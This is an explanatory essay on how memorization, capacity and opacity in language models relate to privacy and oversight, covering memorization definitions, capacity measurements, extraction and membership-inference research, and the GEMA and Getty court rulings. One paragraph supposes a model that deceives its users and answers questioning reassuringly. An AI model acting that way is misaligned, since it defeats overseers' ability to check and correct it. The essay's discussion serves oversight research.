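# Are memorization, capacity and opacity the same problem for oversight and privacy?

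## The claim that memorization, capacity and opacity are one problem

Large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, store some of the data they learn from (memorization), have room to store a great deal of it (capacity), and work in ways that even their builders find hard to explain (opacity). Privacy researchers worry mostly about the stored data, while AI safety researchers worry about relying on systems that nobody fully understands. Because both worries arise from the same very large models, they can look like a single problem that could be solved by making models memorize less, so that they leak less and are easier to check. If that is wrong, a developer who believes it could spend heavily on privacy and then mistake the result for a model that inspectors can understand.

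### How a network learns, and what it keeps

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and large language models have billions of them. Training starts with random parameter values. A program feeds the network examples from a training set and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs were. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one in a thousand gives about 10 bits.

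The computation runs through a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. The numbers produced along the way are called activations, and they change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They multiply the activations by a matrix of parameters, apply a simple function to each result, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and multiply by another matrix. Each number between the two multiplications is the activation of one neuron. MLP layers hold a large share of a transformer's parameters, and researchers often search them for stored facts.

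The purpose of lowering loss on the training set is to produce a model that generalizes, meaning that it does well on examples outside that set. A model overfits when it does markedly better on the training examples than on new ones. For example, a straight line, which has two parameters, will pass near ten points on a graph that lie roughly in a row, while a polynomial with ten parameters can pass exactly through all ten. The polynomial could also fit ten points at random heights, so its perfect fit is no evidence that the curve captures a pattern, and it may swing wildly between the points. An overparameterized model has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. A model's capacity is the largest amount of information about its training data that it can store, measured in bits.

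Overparameterized networks often do well on new data, although they would be expected to overfit. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) points out that a heavily overparameterized model can reach zero error on its training data and still make few errors elsewhere. Memorization therefore needs a definition separate from overfitting. Researchers use several competing definitions, but the core idea is that a model holds information about particular training examples beyond the general patterns they come from. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), likewise attributes memorization in language models to scale and the course of training, not to overfitting alone.

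A model can do some tasks only by memorizing. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind gives the example of matching basketball players to their teams. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in saying which team Donovan Mitchell plays for, so a model can answer only by lookup, that is, by recalling a stored pair of input and output. Many tasks require both a general rule and memorization. For example, a model can form the plural of most English nouns by adding an "s", but it has to store exceptions such as "child" one by one.

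### What a privacy defender wants and what an overseer wants

A privacy defender wants to stop anyone from recovering a person's data from the model. Extraction means getting a model to output its training data, for example by giving it the opening of a document and letting it continue. Membership inference means working out whether a given example was in the training set, typically by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Disclosure* that if a hospital's records went into a model, anyone who learns that a person's record was among them also learns that the person was a patient. Leakage is any way in which a model, or an explanation of it, reveals the model's training data.

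Failed attacks are only limited evidence that a model protects its training data, because a stronger attack might succeed. Cresswell (2025) explains in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that privacy researchers therefore prefer mathematical guarantees, chiefly differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can change the trained model.

Oversight means checking what an AI system does and why, so that people can find and correct faults. Opacity makes this harder. It is the extent to which someone with full access to a model's parameters and activations still cannot explain how the model produces its outputs. Philosophers have begun to distinguish kinds of opacity. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates "prediction opacity", which concerns the outputs of a trained model, from "learning opacity", which concerns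 the training process. Overseers mostly complain about prediction opacity, but the paper suggests that understanding learning better would probably help with it.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, traces many of the risks of AI to opacity. When a model summarizes a financial document, he writes, nobody can say precisely why it chose some words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. If an overseer suspects a model of deceiving its users, questioning it yields only weak evidence, since a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan, which would examine the model's internals and reveal any tendency to deceive or dangerous knowledge. Opacity also limits everyday uses, since the law requires explanations for some mortgage decisions and a lender cannot make them with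 a model that offers none.

An overseer wants to inspect the inside of a model, while a privacy defender wants some of its contents to stay unrecoverable. Anyone who claims that they face one problem has to show that the same change to the model would satisfy both.

### The claim in four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Spare capacity leads models to memorize.
2. Memorized data is what leaks.
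3. Memorized data is what makes the inside of a model unreadable.
4. Limiting memorization therefore serves privacy and oversight together.

This claim combines suggestions from separate lines of research and is not any single author's thesis, although others may well have combined them before. The title of the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* suggests a similar approach, using memorization to study trustworthiness in general.

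The argument that capacity leads to memorization, and memorization to leakage, comes from privacy research and can be reconstructed from how training works. A general pattern lowers the loss on many examples at once, so training tends to find it. No pattern predicts details such as a particular person's telephone number, so some loss remains, and a network with spare parameters can reduce it by storing the number. An attacker who extracts the number gets information that could not be inferred from anything else the model learned. Xiong and colleagues associate larger models with more room to retain training data and greater exposure to extraction, and Tan and colleagues describe vulnerability to membership inference as a hidden drawback of overparameterization. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, lists overfitting and memorization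 together as faults of training that lead to leakage.

The idea that memorized data makes a model unreadable comes from interpretability researchers, who try to describe a network in terms of features, properties of the input that the model represents internally, and circuits, small parts of the network that carry out identifiable steps of computation. Such descriptions work when the features apply to many inputs. A neuron that responds to vertical edges on the left of an image makes sense to people because many images have such edges. Google DeepMind's team argues that pure lookup has no such general features. If no general property of a name predicts the answer, then the intermediate activations can only be arbitrary mixtures, such as three parts "this is LeBron James" to one part "this is Aaron Judge", and the only complete explanation is the whole table of names and answers.

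Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic reached a related idea in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) by asking how a network might store text word for word. Devoting one neuron to recognizing each passage would waste neurons. The network could instead use superposition, storing more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. The researchers proposed that a network memorizes when its features represent single training examples instead of general properties, though they expected this theory to be too simple.

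Neither group was writing about privacy. Their work supports a joint remedy only if the data an attacker can recover is the same data that prevents people from interpreting the model. That assumption could easily be false. A model might leak a few thousand memorized credit card numbers and be uninterpretable for unrelated reasons.

The steps can also fail separately. If spare capacity had little to do with memorization, building smaller models would be a poor remedy. Developers could still limit memorization in other ways, such as removing duplicate documents from the training set, and both parties might gain. If memorized data accounted for only a small part of opacity, reducing memorization would bring the expected benefit to the privacy defender but not to the overseer.

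### Two rival accounts

A more cautious account, which may be called the separability view, holds that memorization, capacity and opacity share a cause and tend to rise together as models grow, but that engineers can change each without changing the others. *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022) supports this for capacity and leakage. It argues that with enough regularization (training adjustments that discourage a model from fitting its data too closely), a larger model can resist membership inference better than a smaller one that performs equally well on new data. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that even memorization and extraction can occur separately. Under standard measures of both, a model can memorize a record that nobody can extract, and it can also reveal a record in full when the usual loss-based tests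 detect nothing unusual.

Supporters of the separability view can use simple cases to separate opacity from memorization. A printed telephone directory works entirely by lookup. Anyone who opens it can read all the data it contains, yet it is easy to understand. A network that learned a general rule from an endless supply of fresh examples would gain little from memorizing any one of them, but its rule might still be too complicated for a person to follow. These cases show that memorization and opacity are different concepts, but they don't show how closely the two go together in the networks that companies train.

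The other rival, the conflict view, holds that interpretability and privacy work against each other, because an explanation of a model is also information about its data. Harder, Bauer and Park (2019), in *Interpretable and Differentially Private Predictions*, start from the worry that a clearly explained prediction can reveal the characteristics of individual data points. Influence functions reveal data directly, because they explain an output by pointing to the training examples that most affected it. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a user who receives such an explanation sees those examples, including any sensitive fields. Cresswell finds that an attacker can use explanations to improve membership inference and, conversely, that the noise developers add in training to achieve differential privacy can make explanations less faithful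 to the model.

The strength of the conflict view depends largely on who receives the explanation. A bank customer who is told why a loan was refused is an outsider, so anything the reasons reveal about other customers is a leak. If an overseer inside the company already has the right to see the training data, an explanation that shows them some of it does much less harm to privacy. The view is strongest when the public, or a regulator without access to the data, has to do the checking.

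According to the four-step claim, a model that developers retrain to memorize less should become easier to explain. On the separability view, it may remain just as opaque, and on the conflict view, the measures that protect the data may make the explanations worse. The separability and conflict views are compatible, since two properties that engineers can adjust separately may still conflict under particular methods.

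### Private facts that a model infers

A model can also harm privacy without revealing any of its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pseudonymous forum user who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre. It needed no training data about the writer, only general knowledge of the city's traffic, which a model with no memory of individuals would still have. As Staab and colleagues observe, memorization endangers only what is in the training data, whereas a model can draw inferences from any text it is given.

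Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, describe the difference as one between a model as a data store and a model as an inference engine. They think research has its priorities wrong. In their count of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, nearly half dealt with leakage of training data and 5.8% with inferring personal attributes. They think the danger of models repeating passages from their initial training is overstated, but they take memorization more seriously in fine-tuning, the later rounds of training on smaller datasets that often come from users.

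KC and colleagues offer an invented but plausible case in which the harm passes through several systems. A cancer survivor, who has a legal right to keep a past diagnosis from insurers, talks to a chatbot about fear of the disease returning and later uses the same chatbot to help fill in an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software puts the applicant in a higher risk group. The chatbot took these details from its memory feature, a store of earlier conversations that the application feeds back to the model as text. They were never in the parameters, so training the model to memorize less would not have helped. The privacy half of the four-step claim therefore concerns only leakage, and a person could fully accept it and still believe, as Mireshghallah and Li do, that the most pressing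 privacy harms lie elsewhere.

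## What counts as memorization

Researchers who measure memorization use at least four definitions, and a passage can count as memorized under one but not another. The four-step claim treats "memorize" as though it had one meaning. A claim that memorization causes leakage or opacity is incomplete unless it specifies a definition.

### Four definitions

Extraction is the most common test of memorization. Usually, a tester gives the model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counts the passage as extractable if the model outputs exactly the next 32. The tester uses greedy decoding, which always picks the token that the model rates most probable. A looser version counts a passage if any prompt produces it. The test is quick, but Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) object in *How much do language models memorize?* that people can coerce a language model into outputting almost any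 string, so the output alone does not prove that the model had stored it.

Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang measured something else in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020): the difference that one example makes to the trained model. This is counterfactual memorization. Take a training set S and an example i in it, with input x and correct label y. If h is the model that training produces, then

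mem(i) = Pr[h(x) = y, training on S] − Pr[h(x) = y, training on S without i]

The probabilities account for the randomness in training. Suppose models label a blurred photograph correctly 95% of the time when it was in their training set and 15% of the time when it was not. The photograph's memorization score is the difference, 0.8. Retraining a network for every example would take far too much computation, so Feldman and Zhang trained many models on random subsets of the data and compared those trained on a given example with those that were not. Later researchers adapted the idea to language models by measuring how accurately they predict a text's tokens instead of a label.

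A third definition relies on compression. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) count a string as memorized if some prompt with fewer tokens than the string makes the model output it exactly. A long prompt might contain the answer, but a short one has less room for it, so the rest of the information has to come from the model. A program searches for the shortest prompt that works, but it may miss one that exists. Morris and colleagues also consider prompting a poor way to compress text, since the prompt often ends up longer than the string.

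Morris and colleagues use a better compressor, the model's own predictions. With a technique called arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gave probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, which is also the model's loss on that token. They compare the trained model M with a reference model R, which stands for general knowledge of the kind of data in question. The unintended memorization of a string x is

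mem(x) = H(x | R) − H(x | R, M)

where H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x that is possible with the help of the models listed. No algorithm can compute that length exactly, so the researchers estimate it from likelihoods. The first term becomes −log₂ p(x | R). The second becomes −log₂ of either p(x | R) or p(x | M), whichever probability is larger. The difference is log₂ [p(x | M) / p(x | R)] when the trained model finds the string more probable than the reference model does, and zero otherwise. For example, if the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 50, the trained model has memorized 150 bits of it.

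This measure needs no retraining and can be computed for a single passage in a single finished model. Morris and colleagues also used it to estimate capacity, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The measure's main weakness is that it depends on the choice of reference model. For ordinary text, they used reference models trained on a much larger dataset that included the text under test. Such a model may have memorized some of the same passages, which the measure then counts as general knowledge.

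### Five hard cases

Applied to cases that are difficult to classify, the definitions give different verdicts.

| Case | Extractable | Counterfactual | Short prompt | Unintended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of 2 to the power 100 | Yes | No, if the model can calculate it or finds it elsewhere in the data | Yes | No, if the reference model also gets it right |
| A random planted string, thoroughly learned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
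| A famous quotation | Yes | No | Yes, if long enough | No, if the reference model knows it |
| A fact stated in thousands of documents | Test hardly applies | No | Usually no | No, if the reference model knows it |
| A training passage reproduced with a few words changed | No | Yes, if scored token by token | No | Yes |

The first case, from Morris and colleagues, is a training document that contains a question about the value of 2 to the power 100, followed by the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that completes the document correctly passes the extraction test whether it recalled the digits or calculated them. It also passes the short-prompt test, because the question takes fewer tokens than the answer. Measuring unintended memorization can distinguish calculation from recall, but only with a suitable reference model. If the reference model were bad at arithmetic, a trained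 model that had learned to multiply would appear to have memorized the digits.

Researchers plant random strings, known as canaries, in training data because no rule can predict their contents. Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and no reference model can encode it in fewer on average. All four definitions agree that a canary is memorized if the model has learned it thoroughly. Even the short-prompt test is reliable here, because there are far fewer short prompts than long strings, so it is very unlikely that any short prompt would produce the right string by luck.

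The definitions disagree when the model has only partly learned the canary. If it gives each correct token a probability of one quarter, encoding the string takes 128 bits, so the model has memorized 576 of the 704. Greedy decoding may still fail to extract the string, because it goes wrong wherever the model gives another token a higher probability. A failed extraction therefore doesn't rule out that the model has memorized most of the string.

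A model that can recite a famous quotation such as Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech has clearly stored the words, since nobody could derive them from the rules of English. But the counterfactual score for the speech depends on what counts as one example. If the developer removes only one web page containing the speech, the model will still learn it from the others, so the score for that page is close to zero. To get a sensible answer, the tester would have to leave out every copy. Unintended memorization is also almost zero, because a broad reference model can recite the speech too.

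Widely known facts barely count as memorized under any of the definitions. Thousands of documents state in different words that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so no single continuation exists to match. "Canberra" is also shorter than almost any question that would elicit it. Yet a model can answer such a question only by lookup, as with the basketball players and their teams.

A medical record with one word changed discloses nearly as much as the original. Tests that require an exact match miss the altered copy, but measures based on probabilities detect it because every token that the model predicts unusually well adds to the score.

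### Guessed and recalled passages

A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorized it if the passage is easy to guess. To check for this, Morris and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of training passages and of 10,000 passages the models had never seen, then tested whether they could complete them. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage correctly. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate on unseen passages, so ordinary language ability accounted for all the successful extractions. The researchers had removed all duplicates from the data, and training sets that contain many copies of the same text could give a different result.

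Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked inside the model for the difference between guessing a passage and recalling it. They studied three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models whose training text is public, and collected passages that the models complete exactly for 32 tokens. They classed a passage as a guess if it follows a repeating or incrementing template, or if its second half largely overlaps with its first. They classed the rest as recalled. One guess, a block of drawing code in which each line repeats the last with the numbers increased by one, has two duplicates in the training data, while a recalled passage from an article about the pilot who crashed a Germanwings airliner has 783.

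They then trained small neural networks of a kind common in image recognition to tell the classes apart from the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. The networks separated guessed, recalled and non-memorized passages well, with an F1 score of 89.0% for the hardest class. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. An earlier four-class scheme, which sorted memorized passages partly by how often they were duplicated, scored 64.7% for its hardest class. Four classes are harder to tell apart than three, but the new scheme still scored well above the best four-class alternative after a correction for chance. Guessed passages depended mostly on lower layers, where attention links repeated elements, and recalled ones on links between neighbouring tokens in the last few layers.

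Dentan and colleagues conclude that the model guesses "a significant proportion" of extractable passages, though they don't give a percentage. Their evidence covers only the attention layers of one model family, and they did not disable any part of a model to confirm that it was responsible. Their rule classes passages by how predictable the text looks. Unlike the comparison with unseen text, it does not test whether a model that had never seen the passage would complete it, so some of the passages it classes as guesses may be recalled.

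Neither study establishes how often a model must see a passage before it can recite it. Dentan and colleagues think duplication is necessary for word-for-word memorization, and cite evidence that developers must plant random canaries at least a few dozen times for a model to memorize them. Morris and colleagues found that a small model could recite a whole sequence of Japanese text from a single token, although their data contained no duplicates. These results may be compatible, because the small models trained on the same data many times, and repeated passes probably have much the same effect as repeated copies.

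### Which definition suits privacy and which suits interpretability

For privacy, the counterfactual definition is closest to the harm, because it measures what changes when a person's data is added to training. If a model would have produced a passage without training on it, extracting the passage reveals nothing that depended on the training copy. Differential privacy also compares training with and without a record, but it limits the largest possible change, whereas Feldman and Zhang measure the change for a particular example. Averages can mislead, since a model that memorizes almost no one's data may still completely expose one person's.

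The comparison should leave out everything about a person, not just one document. If somebody's home address appears on fifty web pages, removing one page makes almost no difference, even though anyone may be able to extract the address. Extraction is still useful proof that an attack works in practice, but it can miss other kinds of leakage. Morris and colleagues could not extract a single passage from some of the models they trained, yet membership inference on those models scored 0.97, where 0.5 is random guessing.

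Interpretability researchers need to know how the model produces an answer, so the distinction between guessing and recall matters more to them than the effect of any one document. A guess based on a template uses a general rule that a person might be able to describe, while recall depends on stored content. Unintended memorization is a useful estimate of how much the model holds about particular examples, but a model with a low figure may still store millions of facts that the reference model also stores, and an explanation of the model would have to cover all of them. Training that lowers counterfactual memorization could therefore protect individuals while leaving most of the stored facts in place.

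### "The data is in the model" in two courts

Within eight days in November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave seemingly opposite answers on whether a model contains its training data.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics in its training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, and received altered versions of the originals. According to the headnotes of the judgment, published as LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), comparing the originals with the outputs of simple prompts is enough to establish memorization. The court held that memorizing the lyrics amounted to reproducing them under copyright law. In its view, it does not matter that nobody can point to a separate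 block of data in the model, because the text is physically fixed in the parameters and a user can call it up.

In effect, the court applied the extraction test with some tolerance for changed words. The objection that a user can coerce a model into saying anything does not apply here, because the prompts were simple and a song title does not contain the lyrics. Guessing is also not a plausible explanation for a long, original text. A counterfactual test that left a single web page out of the training data might well have found no memorization, because popular lyrics appear on many sites. Copyright protects the song rather than a particular page, so the relevant comparison would leave out every copy.

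In London, the photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and dropped its claim about copied outputs after Stability blocked the prompts. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs under British law, because making the parameters would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) states that "the model itself does not store training data", and Getty did not argue that it did. The judge rejected Getty's argument because an infringing copy has to be or contain a reproduction of the work, as Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains.

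In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge described the model's parameters as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". That is true of any neural network, including one that can recite a lyric from its training data, so it does not rule out memorization. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, the same parameters can hold both general patterns and details of particular examples. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues had already extracted training images from diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion. The judge's statement is reasonable if it means that the model is not an archive of its training set, but it would be wrong as a claim that such models never memorize an image.

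The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that particular texts were recoverable from a language model, while the London court accepted an undisputed general description of an image model. A model can contain nine lyrics from its training set without containing most of the other documents in it.

The Munich ruling was still under appeal on 31 July 2026. That day, *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports, the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the AI music company Suno, in a judgment that was not final either. In London, Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025, and Tobitt (2025) quotes the High Court's view that the point of law had "potentially far-reaching ramifications". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal. That appeal is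 unlikely to establish whether Stable Diffusion has memorized any photographs. As Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains, a key question is whether a model has to store a copy of a work at all to count as an infringing copy.

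## How much a model can store, and whether larger models leak more

A model can contain a copy of a text only if it has room for one. If the first two steps of the four-step claim are right, larger models should leak more, and a model too small for its training set should leak little. Both predictions hold in some experiments but not others, mainly because training does not spread a model's capacity evenly over its data.

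### Measuring capacity with random strings

Ordinary text is unsuitable for measuring capacity because a model can lower its loss on a sentence either by storing the sentence or by learning English. Morris and colleagues instead used random strings of 704 bits each, which a model can compress only by storing information about them.

The researchers trained small models with the architecture of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on larger and larger sets of strings. For each set, they added up the bits that the model had memorized. A model memorized a set completely if it had room for it, so the total at first grew in step with the size of the set. It then levelled off, and the researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the capacity was about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes.

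Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. It averaged 3.51 bits in half precision, which uses 16 bits of memory per parameter, and 3.83 in full precision, which uses 32. Doubling the memory raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits hold no training data.

These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. They also come from models with at most 20 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than many that companies release. Applying them to larger models is an extrapolation, although a prediction that Morris and colleagues based on the same figure was fairly accurate for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

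### Why other estimates differ

Using synthetic facts, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A likely reason for the lower figure is that they counted only the facts. A model that reads facts in sentences must also use some of its parameters to learn how the sentences work.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) got a much lower figure, about 0.785 bits, from two-layer transformers that learned random labels. Each training example was a short question with a random answer, and only the answer counted towards the total. With 100 or so possible answers, an example carries about 7 bits, compared with 704 for a random string. The model also has to use parameters to tell thousands of questions apart, which adds nothing to the total. This difference in the task probably explains much of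 the gap.

Developers often adapt a finished model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while leaving the original parameters unchanged. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the random-string method to LoRA adapters, a common type, in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* When they trained all the parameters of a 2.2-million-parameter model, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the full-precision figure from Morris and colleagues. Adapters on the same model stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter.

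How much an adapter stored depended heavily on where it was attached. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the one on the attention layers stored 2.03. This may be because an MLP adapter changes the activations at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions. The underlying model also mattered. A model trained on ordinary text assigns low probability to random strings, so it initially needed 1,165 bits to encode a random string instead of 704, and the adapter had to make up that difference before it could store anything measurable.

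Longer training also raises the estimates. After 16,000 steps, the adapters and the full model had stored 14% to 34% less than they had after 256,000, and the totals were still rising slowly.

| Source | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, half precision | Random strings | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, full precision | Random strings | 3.83 |
| Tan, Du and Feng, all parameters | Random strings | 3.95 |
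| Tan, Du and Feng, adapters | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts | About 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

So there is no universal number of bits per parameter. But the estimates differ only by a factor of about five, which makes no difference for most questions about leakage.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak when the model is only just large enough to fit its training data, and then falls again. Papers published in 2019 by Belkin and colleagues and by Nakkiran and colleagues drew attention to this pattern, which is called double descent. Textbooks used to teach only the first fall and the rise, which they explained by saying that a large model fits the noise in its training data.

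The polynomial from the first section helps explain the peak. Only one polynomial with ten parameters passes through ten given points, and it may have to swing wildly between them. With a hundred parameters, many curves pass through all ten points, and training can settle on a smooth one. With far more points than parameters, no curve can pass through them all, so the best fit has to follow the general trend. The peak occurs between these two cases, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every point and only one way to do it.

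Morris and colleagues could locate the peak more precisely than earlier researchers because they measured both the training set and the model's capacity in bits. They kept the model's size fixed and trained it on more and more text. Performance on new text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the set exceeded it. They suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, and so learns general patterns.

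This suggests that a shortage of capacity encourages generalization, but Song and Ye found that spare capacity does not always cause memorization. They trained small transformers on modular division, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each model saw half of the possible problems and then had to solve the other half. It could memorize the training answers or learn the rule, but only the rule would help with new problems.

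Some models with plenty of room for the training answers learned the rule straight away, so spare capacity alone was not enough to cause memorization. Only larger models showed grokking, in which a model memorizes the training answers and learns the rule much later.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing the data and learning the rule behind it. They timed how long each model took to learn division and how long it took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Models with more spare capacity memorized much faster. By their fitted formula, memorization takes about 3,100 passes through the data when the data would fill half of the model's capacity, but only about 37 when it would fill a tenth. Grokking began at roughly the model size where memorizing became faster than learning division, although the predicted size was typically 48% too high. The experiments covered one kind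 of arithmetic and very small models, so they show only that spare capacity need not lead to memorization.

The type of training also affects how much of its capacity a model uses. Tan, Du and Feng planted secret numbers in the training records for a task and trained an adapter of the same capacity in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct answers, stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% of those in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model itself generates, stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so was not rewarded for one.

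Even within one training run, memorization does not track unused capacity. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite evidence that language models memorize text most readily when training is 10% to 20% complete, although they have more unused capacity before that. They suggest that a model very early in training may not yet have learned enough about language to encode a passage word for word.

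### An average share and ten thousand phone numbers

A modern language model has very little room for its training set as a whole. In 2024, Meta released a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold roughly 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about one bit for every 520 tokens.

The model therefore cannot have memorized more than a tiny part of its training data. Suppose general knowledge of language still leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about each token. Storing the whole training set exactly would then take 30 trillion bits, about a thousand times the model's capacity. Despite its size, the model is not overparameterized for this data, so results about overparameterized models may not apply to it.

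The model can still hold some people's private data, because such data may take up very little of its capacity. A random digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so ten thousand phone numbers of ten random digits each carry about 332,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing them would take about 92,000 parameters, or roughly one in every 87,000 of the model's parameters. Even at Song and Ye's much lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter, it would take only about 423,000. The smallest model that Morris and colleagues measured had a single layer and 80,000 parameters, and in full precision it stored 339,000 bits, slightly more than the phone numbers contain.

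The calculation leaves out the storage needed to link each number to a name. Even if including it made the total ten times as large, the data would take up only about 0.01% of the model, so a shortage of capacity cannot protect the numbers from being memorized.

Whether a model stores a detail such as a phone number depends on how much doing so lowers its training loss, and repetition can make that reduction much larger. Storing a phone number that appears once in the training set lowers the loss by at most 33 bits on each pass through the data. If the number appears in a hundred documents, storing it lowers the loss by up to 3,300 bits. A model with limited capacity can therefore lower its total loss more by storing the repeated number than by storing many numbers that each appear once.

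### Early evidence that larger models leak more

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues found that extraction increased with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and prompt length. The effect of prompt length is another reason a failed extraction proves little. A short prompt may fit many documents, so the model may not reproduce a passage it has stored until a longer prompt identifies it.

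Newer models still show the effect of repetition, though its strength varies. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, a 2026 paper, tested whether models would continue training documents correctly for 50 tokens. The model Comma did so in 0.9% of attempts for passages that occurred once in its training data and in 48.5% for those that occurred at least ten times, although the second group had only 26 passages. For OLMo 3, whose most repeated group had 211 passages, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 2.8%.

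The effect of model size is harder to interpret, because a larger model is also better at guessing. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. They gave the openings of Wikipedia passages to OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model with public training data, and checked the next 10 tokens. It completed 7.5% of the training passages correctly, but also 1.8% of the unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. A study that counted every correct 10-token continuation could mistake better guessing for more leakage. The early work on model size mostly used 50-token continuations, which are much harder to guess, so its main result probably still holds.

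The same comparison can detect memorized text that nobody could extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues tested 50-token passages from books on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. For some books, even a 10⁻²⁷ probability of generating a passage was too high to explain by guessing, which indicates that the model had memorized something about the passage. At a billion continuations per second, it would take about 30 billion years, on average, to generate a passage with that probability. A larger model can therefore hold more information about its training data without all of it appearing in its outputs.

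### Parameters and membership inference

Membership inference can succeed where extraction fails. In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan and colleagues proved that membership inference gets easier as a model gains parameters, at least for linear regression.

Suppose a researcher has many measurements and one outcome for each of n people. The outcome is a weighted sum of the measurements plus random noise. The model has one parameter for each of the p measurements it uses. When p is larger than n, many choices of parameters fit the data exactly, and the fitting method picks the one with the smallest parameters overall. An attacker knows a person's measurements and sees the model's prediction, but doesn't know the true outcome.

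For anyone in the training set, the model outputs the recorded outcome exactly, including its noise. For a new person, it combines many small parameters, and the result tends to be close to zero. As p grows, predictions for new people shrink further, while those for people in the training set keep their full spread. The attacker can guess that a person with an unusually large positive or negative prediction was in the training set.

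Tan and colleagues measure success by the attacker's advantage, the share of members the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of non-members the attacker mistakes for members. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. With 400 people, 20,000 available measurements and a noise variance of 1, their formula gives an advantage of nearly 0 at 800 parameters, about 0.49 at 4,000 and about 0.73 at 20,000. The advantage would approach 1 if the number of parameters and measurements grew without limit while the number of people stayed the same.

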